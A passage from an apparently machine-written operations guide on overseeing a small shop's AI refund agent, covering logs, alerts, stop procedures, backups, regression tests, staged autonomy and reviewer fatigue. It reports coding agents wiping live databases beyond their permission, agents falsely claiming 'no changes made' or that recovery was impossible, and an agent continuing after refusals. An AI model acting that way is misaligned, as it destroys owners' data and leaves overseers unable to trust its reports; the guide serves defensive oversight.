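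The shop's harness can do the same by requesting a new access token a few minutes before the old one expires. If renewal fails because of a timeout, the harness tries again. If the service refuses, the harness saves the run's progress, stops and alerts an employee. It should never pass the error to the model to solve. The PocketOS agent started searching for a token after a credential failed, and each expiry can cause another such failure.

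Background renewal works well for access tokens, but it keeps a job running even if nobody wants it any more. The agent therefore also needs an end date that only a person can change.

An expired credential can stop a workflow without warning. Buildkite offers token lifetimes from one day to a year and emails the user three days before a token expires, according to its *API access tokens now support expiry dates*. Three days is short notice for a small team. If a token expires on Monday evening, the email arrives on Friday evening, and someone who first sees it on Monday morning has one working day to act. If the token's owner has left, perhaps nobody will read the email.

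The shop should put the date in a shared calendar two weeks ahead, and choose a Tuesday or Wednesday morning, when someone is there to fix a mistake. Buildkite doesn't let users extend a token, so the owner creates a new one, switches the harness over, checks that a run succeeds and then revokes the old one. Replacing a key is easier if it exists in only one place. When Railway changes a database password, it updates the services that refer to the password through Railway's settings, but the customer has to find every copy typed into code.

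How long a key should last depends on what happens when it expires. If the support agent's key expires, employees answer 40 emails by hand that day, whereas an expired checkout key stops all sales until someone notices. If the agent and the checkout have separate keys, the shop can set the agent's key to expire after 90 days without putting the checkout at risk. The shop also has to look for old tokens, because Buildkite left existing ones without an expiry date when it introduced token expiry, and other providers may do the same.

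**Providers without narrow scopes.** A user on Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun, asked for a read-only token and was told that tokens should inherit the access of the user who creates them. A possible workaround is to create an extra user with a limited role and make the token from that account. The shop would need to test this on Railway, because the documentation also says a workspace token has access to everything in the workspace.

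A provider may also offer narrower access through OAuth. Railway, for example, has separate OAuth permissions for viewers, members and administrators, and the user chooses which workspaces or projects to share. Setting up OAuth takes more work than copying a token, but it can limit a reporting agent to viewer access on one project.

If neither works, the shop can open a second account with the provider and keep test systems there, so even the broadest test token can't reach live data. For live systems, it can put the broad token behind a narrow tool of its own, as it does with refunds. The agent can then request one operation, and the token stays in the harness. The tool adds code to maintain, and the broad token is still dangerous if it leaks, so the token needs the shortest lifetime the provider allows.

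Some access isn't worth setting up. If an agent would need a full-access token to change a domain twice a year, it can write out the change for an employee to make.

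## Noticing a bad run, stopping it and undoing it

Narrow tools, budgets and short-lived access still let some mistakes through, such as refunding the wrong order when a customer has two. The shop then needs a record of what happened, a way to stop the agent and a way to repair the damage.

### What a log entry has to hold

A log should let an employee who was on holiday work out what a run did and why the harness allowed it. Du and colleagues recommend recording every tool call, with its arguments and return value, in a searchable form. They also warn against accepting an agent's statement that it has finished in place of a record of what the software did. The harness should therefore write the log and store it where none of the agent's credentials can change or delete it.

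This is the entry for the broken mug in order 4127, with a placeholder for the model's name:

```json
{
  "run": "2026-11-17-0023",
  "step": 2,
  "time": "2026-11-17T10:12:31Z",
  "input": "email 58213",
  "model_version": "example-model-2026-10-01",
  "prompt_version": "support-14",
  "credential": "support-agent-live-maria",
  "tool_call": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": {"order_number": "4127", "amount_cents": 3500,
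                  "reason": "damaged"}
  },
  "checks": {
    "tool_allowed": "pass",
    "schema": "pass",
    "business_rules": "pass",
    "values_used": {"paid_cents": 3500, "refunded_before_cents": 0,
                    "returned_by_bank": false},
    "one_clear_order": "pass"
  },
  "approval": {"by": "jonas", "time": "2026-11-17T10:40:05Z"},
  "outcome": {"status": "paid", "idempotency_key": "rf-7c1e",
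              "provider_reference": "90417"},
  "run_cost_usd": 0.025
}
```

The harness writes the first part of each entry, including the approval, before it contacts the payment provider, and adds the outcome afterwards. If an entry has an approval but no outcome, the refund may or may not have gone through, and an employee can use the idempotency key to help find it in the provider's records.

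The log entry includes the figures that the checks used, because the order record may have changed by the time anyone investigates. It also includes the exact model and prompt versions, which show whether bad runs began after an update. A general model name such as "latest" doesn't show this, because the provider can point it at a different model. Approval times are also recorded because they can show that an employee approved refunds too quickly to have read them, such as ten in 20 seconds.

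Refused calls and simple reads need log entries too, because a run that ends in a wrong refund often went wrong several steps earlier. At eight model calls per email, the log grows by about 320 entries a day, which fits easily in an ordinary database table.

The entry leaves out the customer's name, address and message, and identifies the email only by number. The refund tool's reason comes from a fixed list, so the model can't copy personal details into that field. To check what the model was given, an employee needs the full text of the run, including the customer's email. The harness can keep that text in a separate store that only two people can open, and delete it after 30 days. The reason to delete it is privacy, since a month of text would take up less than 100 MB and cost little to store.

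The short entries also need to be deleted after a set period, perhaps a year. Anyone who can open the order system can use an order number to identify the customer, so European data protection law treats these entries as personal data too. Neither store should ever contain passwords or keys.

### Reconstructing a wipe without a proper log

Wisp, which makes blog-publishing software, had to investigate without such a log after a coding agent emptied its live database. Its report, *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July 2026, begins with a returning user who gets a new account. The application's logs and recent code changes showed nothing wrong.

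The users table had three rows, all created after the wipe. The database's internal statistics showed that something had removed and recreated whole tables, not just deleted their rows. Only tables managed by Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure, had lost their data, which pointed to a Prisma command. The team searched nearly 2,000 saved transcripts of Claude Code sessions and found the command, timestamped 14:32:39. The first new account appeared 72 seconds later.

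Just before running the command, the agent wrote that it would do only read-only checks. Immediately afterwards it wrote, "Prod is completely healthy. No changes made: all read-only." Anyone who relied on that summary would have looked for the cause elsewhere.

Wisp calls it luck that Claude Code had saved the transcript on the developer's machine. An agent that can delete files on that machine could have deleted the transcript too.

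### Alerts that someone can act on

Unlike a large company, the shop can't pay someone to watch a dashboard, so it needs a few alerts that rarely go off by mistake, each with a response that the harness carries out automatically. The ordinary levels below are assumptions, to be replaced with counts from the shop's own log.

| Signal | Ordinary level | Alert level | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|---|
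| Model cost | $7 a day | $3 in an hour | Start no new runs |
| Calls that a check refuses | 2 a day | 8 in a day | Hold all refunds for an employee |
| The same error from one tool | Rare | 3 runs in a row | Start no new runs |
| Refunds | 8 a day | 6 in an hour | Hold the sixth and all later ones for an employee |

A burst of refusals can mean that someone is attacking the agent, or that a change to the order system has broken a check. The harness can't distinguish between the two, but holding refunds is a sensible response to both.

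The shop can estimate how often an alert will go off for no reason. Eight refunds in an eight-hour day is an average of one an hour. If refunds arrived independently, an hour with four or more would occur about 38 times in a year of 250 working days, and an hour with six or more about once. Real complaints come in clusters, for example after a batch of badly packed mugs, so false alarms will be more frequent. Staff would learn to ignore an alert set at four, while an alert set at six limits the loss in one hour to five refunds of €50, or €250. Someone who keeps to five refunds an hour will not trigger the alert, so only the daily cap will stop them.

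Nobody reads alerts overnight, so the automatic responses only remove permissions from the agent. At worst, a false alarm makes some customers wait until morning. The shop can avoid most of the problem by paying refunds only during working hours and letting the agent write drafts overnight.

A harness can't send an alert after it has crashed, so it should send a signal every hour to a separate monitoring service, which alerts an employee if a signal doesn't arrive.

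Alerts help with damage that builds up over minutes or hours. They come too late for incidents like the nine-second PocketOS deletion, where only narrow access permissions or a good backup helps.

### Stopping the agent without its cooperation

Typing "stop" into the agent's conversation is not a stop procedure. The model reads the message only on its next pass, may not follow it, and can't pass it on to other runs. Du and colleagues require that an operator can override an agent immediately when it controls an instrument. For the shop, the procedure has four steps:

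1. **Disable the trigger.** An employee switches off the program that checks the mailbox, so that no new runs start.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** The employee revokes the agent's keys at the payment provider, the order system and the model provider, using those companies' own websites. Without the model key, every run fails at its next pass. Because some access tokens keep working for a while after revocation, the employee also shuts down the harness.
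3. **Halt the queue.** Approved refunds and delayed emails may be waiting in a queue that another program handles. The employee pauses that program and leaves the queue as it is, since some of the entries are legitimate and all of them are evidence.
4. **Check for actions in flight.** The employee looks in the log for requests with no outcome and compares them with the payment provider's records. This needs a personal login, because the agent's key no longer works.

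The order of these steps matters. If the employee revokes the keys first, the mailbox program keeps starting runs that fail, which adds to the confusion. If the employee checks for actions in progress before halting the queue, the queue can send another refund a minute later.

A single "off" switch in the harness is faster, and the shop should have one. The harness checks the switch before every tool call and blocks the call if it is set to off. But the switch relies on the harness working properly, so the full procedure has to work without the harness.

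The steps should fit on one page, with a link to each website, and all six employees should be allowed to use them. Only the agent's owner should restart the agent, after finding the cause and deciding whether to restore all its authority. The shop should also practise the steps once during a quiet hour. It will usually find that only one person, who may be away when needed, has the password for the payment provider.

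### How to undo each kind of action

The shop has to arrange most kinds of undo before the agent acts. The support agent can take only some of the actions in this table, and the coding agent that maintains the shop's software could take others.

| Action | How to undo it | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a record | Soft deletion: the record gets a "deleted" mark and disappears from view, and a separate program removes it after 30 days | Usually nothing within the 30 days |
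| Change a price or a product page | Staged change: the agent edits a copy, and an employee compares it with the original before publishing | Nothing before publishing; afterwards, any sales at the wrong price |
| Send an email | A delay before sending | Everything, once the email has gone |
| Pay a refund | A delay, then a request for repayment | Whatever the customer doesn't pay back |
| Empty a database | A backup | Changes since the last backup |

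Soft deletion doesn't protect data if the agent's credential also permits permanent deletion, so only the separate clean-up program should have that permission. That program also has to erase customers' data when they ask the shop to do so.

For staged changes, the reviewer needs a list that makes the dangerous part easy to see. Prisma 8, the newest version of the tool in the Wisp case, labels each planned operation and marks those that would destroy data. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that the command for updating a development database will not run unattended if a change would destroy data, and that it lists the operations responsible. Someone can still approve the list, but the approval covers only those operations. Older versions had an option that allowed whatever data loss the command caused, and the error message shown to the agent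 named that option.

A delay works only if somebody looks at the queue before the delay ends. A one-hour delay on a refund requested at 6 p.m. achieves nothing in a shop that closes at 5. It would be better to release all refunds at 11 a.m. the next working day, after an employee has read the list at 10.

Once an action has taken effect, often the only remaining option is a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the old one. Suppose an agent mistakenly cancels order 4131 for a mug, returns the mug to stock, refunds €35 and emails the customer. To offset these actions, an employee reserves a mug, sends the customer a link to pay the €35 again, and apologises in a second email. These steps can fail if someone else has bought the last mug or the customer has lost patience.

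A team designing an agent workflow should write down how to undo or offset each step, and put the steps that are hard to undo last. For example, if the agent checks an order, reserves the stock and waits for approval before it pays or emails anyone, most failures will happen while the completed steps are still easy to reverse.

### What a daily backup saves

Suppose the shop backs up its order database every day at 3 a.m. and takes five €50 orders an hour around the clock. On a Tuesday at 3 p.m., a coding agent empties the database. An employee notices at 3.30 p.m. and starts a restore, which takes four hours.

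The backup is 12 hours old, so the shop has lost its record of 60 orders. Staff can rebuild these from payment records and confirmation emails, which at five minutes each takes five hours. The shop also can't sell anything properly between 3 p.m. and 7.30 p.m., which costs about 22 orders, or €1,100 in sales. Two different quantities determine the loss:

lost records = time of the wipe − time of the last good backup

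time out of service = time to notice + time to restore

More frequent backups improve only the first.

| Backup | Most orders to rebuild | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 120 | 4.5 hours |
| Every six hours | 30 | 4.5 hours |
| Every hour | 5 | 4.5 hours |

Many database hosts also offer point-in-time recovery, which stores every change and can restore the database to the minute before the wipe. This is often worth the extra charge for a shop that takes payments.

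Before restoring anything, the employee should close the shop and save a copy of the damaged database. A restore would overwrite any data added since the damage, such as the three accounts that users created at Wisp after the wipe.

Damage that builds up over several days needs a different fix. If an agent has been writing wrong addresses into orders since Monday and someone notices on Thursday, restoring Sunday's backup would erase three days of good orders. Instead, the employee should load the backup into a separate database and copy back only the affected addresses. That works only if Sunday's backup still exists, so the shop should keep backups for longer than a mistake is likely to go unnoticed, and a month is a reasonable starting point.

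### Backups that the agent can't delete

A backup is little help if the command that deletes the data also deletes the backup. This happened in March 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes entire cloud systems from a written description. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, he forgot to give the agent the file listing what already existed, so it created duplicates. After he supplied the file, the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command to clean up. Because the file also described the live platform, the command removed that too, including its database and backup snapshots.

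The platform's database contained two and a half years of coursework. In Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt*, Grigorev explains that the automated backups disappeared with the database and that he had never fully tested restoring one. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data within about a day. PocketOS also needed its host to recover its data, but small teams should not plan on such help.

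The shop should send a daily copy to a second provider, using an account kept only for that purpose. The program that makes the backups needs permission to add new files there, but not to change or delete existing ones. The account's password must not be on any machine where an agent runs.

Every three months, an employee should restore the latest copy into an empty test database, count the orders, open the most recent one and note how long it took. The four hours in the example are only a guess until someone has done this. Grigorev now plans regular restore tests, has added protection against deletion, and runs every destructive command himself.

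### The July 2026 wipe and the Replit case

Eighteen days after Wisp published its account, the same Prisma command emptied another live database. *Incident 1676* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, describes a developer who let a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 repair a personal project's database. The developer had given the agent access to the live database, which was hosted on Supabase.

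The command, "prisma migrate diff", compares two versions of a database's structure. To work out what one version should look like, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow database", which it empties before replaying every past change to the structure. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables in it.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, on a Russian security news site, that the database was destroyed ten minutes after the session started. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its users, reviews and likes. Prisma rebuilt the database structure from outdated files, so two tables that those files didn't mention disappeared completely. Backups restored only part of the data, and the developer had to rebuild and refill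 parts of the site from other sources. Both accounts rely on the developer's Reddit post, and nobody seems to have confirmed them independently, but Wisp's investigation shows that the command can cause this kind of loss.

Two existing safeguards didn't help. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the live and shadow databases, but a warning in the documentation can't block a command. Since August 2025, Prisma's software has also detected when a popular coding agent tries to run its "reset" command, but in this case the agent ran a different command, whose name suggests it only compares things. An approval gate that holds only commands listed as dangerous would also have let it through, unless someone had thought to list it.

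Madden argues that the remedy is to remove such traps from the tool, and reports that Prisma 8 no longer needs a shadow database. He works on the product he recommends, but he concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the live database's credentials from connecting to it directly. A read-only credential for the live database would have prevented the wipe whichever version of Prisma the developer used.

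The best-known earlier case happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesspeople, was building an app there. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted live data during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. SaaStr reports losing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, after nine days of work and eleven warnings in capital letters.

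Those warnings were only instructions. SaaStr says the bigger cause was that development and live use shared a single database, which the team hadn't realised. Replit then began to separate development and live databases. According to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses another one.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback that covered database changes, and SaaStr recovered its data. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now describes checkpoints that save the project's files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases.

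Claude Opus 5 is far stronger than any model available in July 2025, but less data was recovered from backups in the later case because the backups were worse. The newer agent did at least report promptly and accurately that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Agents gave one accurate report, one false report that all was lost and one false report that all was well, so an owner can't rely on what an agent writes after a wipe. The owner should check the database, then the backups, and then call the host, even if the agent has written that recovery is impossible.

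### Rerunning old cases after a change

Updates introduce many faults. A new model may approve refund claims that the old one would have refused, or a reworded prompt may improve replies to one kind of email and worsen replies to another. The shop can catch some of these faults with a regression set, a small collection of test cases that it reruns whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes.

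Published research can't replace the shop's own tests here. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for those that change systems. The shop already has 200 old emails from choosing its task, and 30 of them, with the names changed, are enough to start:

| Type of case | Number | The run passes if the agent |
|---|---|---|
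| Complaint about one clear order | 12 | Requests the right refund |
| Request that needs a person's judgement | 8 | Passes it to an employee |
| Complaint that fits two orders | 5 | Drafts a question to the customer |
| Prompt injection or a false claim | 5 | Requests no refund and reveals nobody else's data |

Each test case also needs a copy of the orders it refers to, so every run starts from the same data. Code can compare the requested refund with the expected one, and an employee can read a few drafts. The tests use the trial credentials and a separate budget.

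One run per case isn't enough, because the model's output varies. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent fail a particular case one time in five. A single run misses that fault 80% of the time, three runs miss it about half the time, and ten runs miss it 11% of the time. The shop could run the five attack cases ten times each and the other 25 three times each. Those 125 runs would cost about $22 at eight calls per run.

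The shop should change one thing at a time and run the set on both the old and new versions. A case that already failed before the update needs attention, but doesn't count against the update. If the new version does worse on any case that could lose real money, the shop should go back to the old one. To be able to do that, it needs to keep the old prompt and tool definitions and check how long the provider will offer the old model.

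Every incident should lead to a new case. An employee has to save the email and order data at the time, with personal details removed, because the full text of the run disappears after 30 days.

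## Granting autonomy in stages

The shop can use staged autonomy to find out whether the agent is ready to pay refunds without an employee. This means granting authority in steps, one type of action at a time, based on recorded evidence, with a rule for taking it back. A regression set can show that an update hasn't broken the cases it contains, but 30 old emails are too small a sample to show that the agent is ready to pay refunds on its own.

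### Five stages for a small refund

For refunds of up to €50, the shop begins with shadow runs, in which the agent works on real emails but the harness records the agent's refund requests without paying them. An employee answers the same emails as usual, without seeing those requests, and code compares the two sets of refunds afterwards. The owner looks at each disagreement, since the employee may have made the mistake. The harness has to save a copy of the order when the email arrives, or the agent may find that the employee has already paid the refund. These runs need a key that can read live orders but can't make payments.

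In the drafting stage, the employee sees the agent's proposed refund and reply, corrects them, and enters the refund by hand. In the approval stage, the harness holds each refund call until an employee accepts it, then pays. In the "act and notify" stage, the harness pays without waiting, and an employee reads a list of the day's refunds that afternoon. In the final stage, the agent acts alone within its limits, and an employee checks ten refunds a week.

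A good record in shadow runs doesn't justify moving an agent straight to full autonomy. Shadow runs move no money and send no replies to customers, so they can't show how the agent handles a lost response from the payment provider or a customer's complaint about its reply.

The harness stores the current stage for each type of action in a setting that the agent can't change. The same agent can read orders on its own while its replies remain drafts and an employee handles refunds over €50.

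Scales like this are older than LLMs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs everything the agent does, and a collaborator shares the planning and the work with it. A consultant advises while the agent leads, an approver steps in only for specified risks, and an observer can only monitor.

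| Stage | Who pays the refund | What an employee reads | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | The employee | Disagreements, afterwards | None, because the agent changes nothing |
| Draft | The employee | Every proposal, before payment | Collaborator |
| Act after approval | The harness, once an employee accepts | Every call, before payment | Approver |
| Act and notify | The harness | Every refund, the same day | Observer |
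| Act alone within limits | The harness | Ten refunds a week | Observer |

The match is loose, because Feng and colleagues describe a user's relationship with an agent over a whole task, while the shop's stages apply to one type of action. Their most useful point for the shop is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. It can also be safe to give a weak agent a lot of autonomy if its task is narrow. A better model is therefore not enough reason by itself to move up a stage. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify an agent's level of autonomy, but for now the shop has to rely on its own records.

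Podala Narasimha sorts tools into those that observe, those that propose a change for a person to review, and those that act. He lets acting tools run automatically in development, with a notice in staging, and only after approval in production. He gives no rule for relaxing the production limits on a tool with a good record, so the shop's refund tool would always need approval. Meta's Rule of Two also calls for supervision of that tool.

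The shop can reasonably stay at the approval stage, since reviewing eight refunds a day at two minutes each takes 16 minutes. A shop that moves beyond this stage accepts some risk of prompt injection to save that time, and relies on its caps of €50 per order and €500 a day to keep any loss bearable.

### How many clean runs to require

Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in a fraction p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that n of them in a row contain no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

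highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence

An agent that fails 1% of the time would complete 300 runs without a mistake only 4.9% of the time, so 300 clean runs are good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%.

The time this takes depends on how often the action occurs. The table assumes that each review takes two minutes.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs | Review time | Days at 40 a day | Days at 8 a day | Days at 5 a day |
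|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 300 | 10 hours | 7.5 | 37.5 | 60 |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 hours | 75 | 375 | 600 |

The shop handles 40 emails a day, but the 40-a-day column applies only to actions that happen in every run, such as drafting a reply. The shop pays about eight refunds a day, so it needs 37.5 working days to reach 300. A firm with five runs a day needs 60 days for the 1% standard. The 0.1% standard takes so long that the firm will probably have changed models before it finishes.

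The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm a mistake does. Over 250 working days the shop pays 2,000 small refunds. If 1% are wrong and each costs the full €50, it loses €1,000 a year. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take 90 more hours of review and save at most €900 a year, so 1% is probably good enough for small refunds. The same rate would be far too high for sending replies if each mistake revealed another customer's address, because at 40 emails a day that would happen twice a week. The shop should keep those replies as drafts.

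Before the count starts, the owner has to write down what a failure is. For refunds, it could be paying on the wrong order, paying a claim that staff would have refused, or getting the amount wrong by more than €5, but not writing a clumsy sentence in a draft.

A trial can continue after a failure. One failure in about 475 runs supports the same 1% limit, as do two failures in about 630. Extending a trial after a failure gives a weak agent extra chances, so the real confidence is somewhat below 95%. Restarting the count after every failure is much worse, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would reach 300 clean runs in a row after about 1,900 runs on average. Restarting makes sense only if the shop has changed something to fix the cause of the failure.

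### Why a clean record doesn't cover attacks

The calculation assumes that future emails will resemble the ones in the trial. Attackers break this assumption because they choose what to send. The 300 emails from ordinary customers may include no attacks, in which case the agent's record doesn't show how it would respond to one. An attacker who finds wording that works can also send it repeatedly, making a rare failure constant. The attack cases in the regression set help, but they test only wording the shop already knows. Protection against attacks has to come from limits on what the agent can do at every stage.

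Unfamiliar emails cause a similar problem even when nobody intends an attack. Suppose one email in 500 comes from someone who received a mug as a present and doesn't know the order number, and the agent gets every one of these wrong. There is a 55% chance that 300 emails contain none. The agent is still within the 1% limit, since it fails on only 0.2% of all emails. But in the week after Christmas, one email in ten might be of this kind, which would raise the failure rate to 10% with no change to the agent.

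Runs can also fail to be independent. If 40 of the 300 emails are about the same badly packed batch of mugs, they test the agent on almost the same problem 40 times. The shop should count them as one case, or at least spread the trial over enough weeks to include different products and complaints.

### What an employee approves

At the approval gate, an employee needs enough information to judge the refund without opening three other programs. The screen for the broken mug could look like this:

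```
Refund €35.00 to the card used for order 4127

Customer wrote:    "The mug arrived with its handle broken off."
Order 4127:        1 mug, €35.00, delivered 13 November
Refunded before:   €0.00
Can we undo this?  No
Answer by:         17:00 today

[Refund]   [Refuse]   [Refuse and give me this email]
```

The harness fills in the order details from the database and copies the customer's words from the email. Podala Narasimha would also show the reviewer the requester's identity, the agent's reasons and a preview of the change. The shop should put the agent's reasons below the facts or hide them until the employee asks for them, because a model that has accepted a false claim in an email will repeat it in fluent prose.

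*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, recommends showing whether the user can reverse an action. It also explains why a plain "refuse" button may not be enough. One programmer interviewed for the study had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The programmer felt that it had found a way round the refusals. An employee may want to refuse only one refund because the amount is wrong, or to take the whole email away from the agent, which the third button in the example does by ending the run.

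An approval must apply only to the exact call on the screen. If the harness recorded only that an employee had approved a refund on order 4127, the model could request €35, wait for approval and then request €50. Podala Narasimha solves this by attaching the approval to a hash of the tool's name and arguments. The harness computes the hash when it displays the request and again before it pays, and a changed amount produces a different hash. Two identical calls produce the same hash, so the harness must also mark each approval as used after one payment.

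Approvals should expire because the facts can change before the harness pays, for example if an outage at the payment provider delays a refund. The harness rechecks its business rules just before payment, but those rules can't cover every change. The customer might have written again to ask for a new mug instead of her money. If approvals expire at the end of the working day, a refund that an employee approved on Friday can't go out on Monday after such an email. Unanswered requests should expire too, and the harness must treat silence as a refusal and put the email in an employee's queue.

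### How careful reviewers become careless

Salerno and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. Careful users would do the same if 93% of the requests were sound, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. How people respond to a bad request matters more. In Anthropic's later test with paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command.

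Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about their own habits between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 42.1% said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A third (33.6%) had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the generated code, and shipping it once a test had worked.

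The 42.1% figure is for skipping the agent's reasoning, which is less serious than approving a request unread. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures may be worse. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, and only one of the 18 interviewees worked at a company with 50 or fewer people. The survey is good evidence that attention fades among programmers who see many requests, but it doesn't show how quickly an employee at the shop would tire of reviewing eight refunds a day.

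Anthropic has found that experienced users of its agents approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often, so more automatic approval does not always mean less control.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct. A reviewer at the shop could make the same mistake by approving a refund because it passed the harness's four checks, none of which can establish that the mug was broken. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and 17 interviews are too few to measure how common the shortcuts are. The researchers expect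 less experienced people to find oversight harder, but they didn't interview any.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent makes people worse at overseeing it. They build on what Bainbridge (1983) called the irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its supervisor gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. Routine requests also encourage quick, habitual judgements, so the reviewer is poorly prepared to recognise a rare bad request.

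If 1% of the shop's refunds are wrong, a reviewer who is shown eight a day will see a wrong one about every 12 working days, and less often with a better agent.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people might adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but note that people rarely study explanations in detail, which fits what Salerno and colleagues found about agents' reasoning. They also reject the idea that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, because that would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

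The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper, not an experiment. Some of its evidence on coding agents comes from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent support for each other. The evidence that AI use weakens people's thinking comes partly from other activities, such as writing essays, and doesn't show that an employee who approves refunds for a year gets worse at judging them.

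Careless review has a direct effect on the promotion rule, because every mistake that the reviewer misses counts as a clean run. The limit on the failure rate then becomes:

3/(n × share of mistakes that the reviewer notices)

If the reviewer notices 70% of mistakes, 300 apparently clean refunds support a failure rate below 1.4%, not 1%. If the reviewer notices only 13.6%, the limit rises above 7%. Many approvals in a row are therefore weak evidence unless the shop knows how carefully the reviewer checked the refunds. Salerno and colleagues similarly point out that when software learns from past approvals, repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than what the user wants.

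The shop can measure the reviewer's attention by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Once a week, the harness shows the reviewer a refund for the wrong order and blocks the payment even if the reviewer accepts it. If the reviewer catches 20 out of 20, the same rule gives a miss rate below about 15%. The planted errors may also help by giving the reviewer something to find more often than every 12 days. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests can become staff surveillance, so the owner should explain them in advance and use the results to change the workload, not to rate people.

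An employee who sees the agent's proposed refund first is more likely to agree with it. Shadow runs largely avoid this problem because the employee decides on the refund before anyone compares it with the agent's. In later stages, the shop can keep a little of this benefit by occasionally hiding the agent's amount until the employee has entered one.

### Asking less often

People commonly respond to concerns about reviewer fatigue by arguing that people would review well if agents asked them less often and only about decisions that matter. Mitchell and colleagues propose deciding in advance what an agent may do without approval, using code to check whatever needs no judgement, and grouping related actions for review.

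*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested one version of this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model reviewed the actions automatically. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

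Standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked less overreach, by 20.1 percentage points compared with approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points compared with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Setting up the rules took time, so the total time people spent wasn't reliably lower.

This group set 140 rules, which implies 35 people and 245 chances to stop an unwanted action. They allowed 148 of these actions, or 60%, compared with roughly 40% for the people who were asked to approve every action. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 actions when the agent asked, so badly written rules don't explain most of the failures.

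This is evidence that seeing fewer requests doesn't by itself make people careful. It is weaker evidence against well-chosen requests, because "ask" sent most of the unwanted actions back to the same people to decide. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why people with rules approved more. The participants also weren't risking their own money.

The shop should settle as many cases as possible with "allow" or "never". The refund tool already blocks payments to new accounts and payments over €50. Once the agent has a good enough record, the harness can allow ordinary small refunds within the caps. An employee would then review only refunds marked "other", a customer's second refund in a month, and complaints that arrive long after delivery. If those make up two of the eight refunds each day, the employee can spend five minutes on each and still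 finish sooner than before.

An employee can also review small refunds together in a list at 10 a.m., before payments go out at 11. The list makes it easier to notice three refunds to one address, which would look ordinary if the employee saw them hours apart. The screen shouldn't have an "approve all" button, because the employee could then approve refunds without reading them.

### Taking authority back

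An agent earns authority through its record with a particular model, set of tools and kind of email. When any of these changes, that record no longer fully applies.

| Trigger | What the harness does | What restores the old stage |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident, such as leaked data or a successful attack | Holds all refunds for approval, or stops the agent if nobody knows the cause | A fix, a new test case and a new count |
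| Two wrong refunds in four weekly samples | Holds all refunds for approval | A fix and a new count |
| A new model | Holds all refunds for approval | The regression set and a new count |
| A changed tool | Holds all refunds for approval | Tests of the tool, the regression set and a short period of approvals |
| A new type of email | Holds only the refunds from those emails | A separate count for that type |

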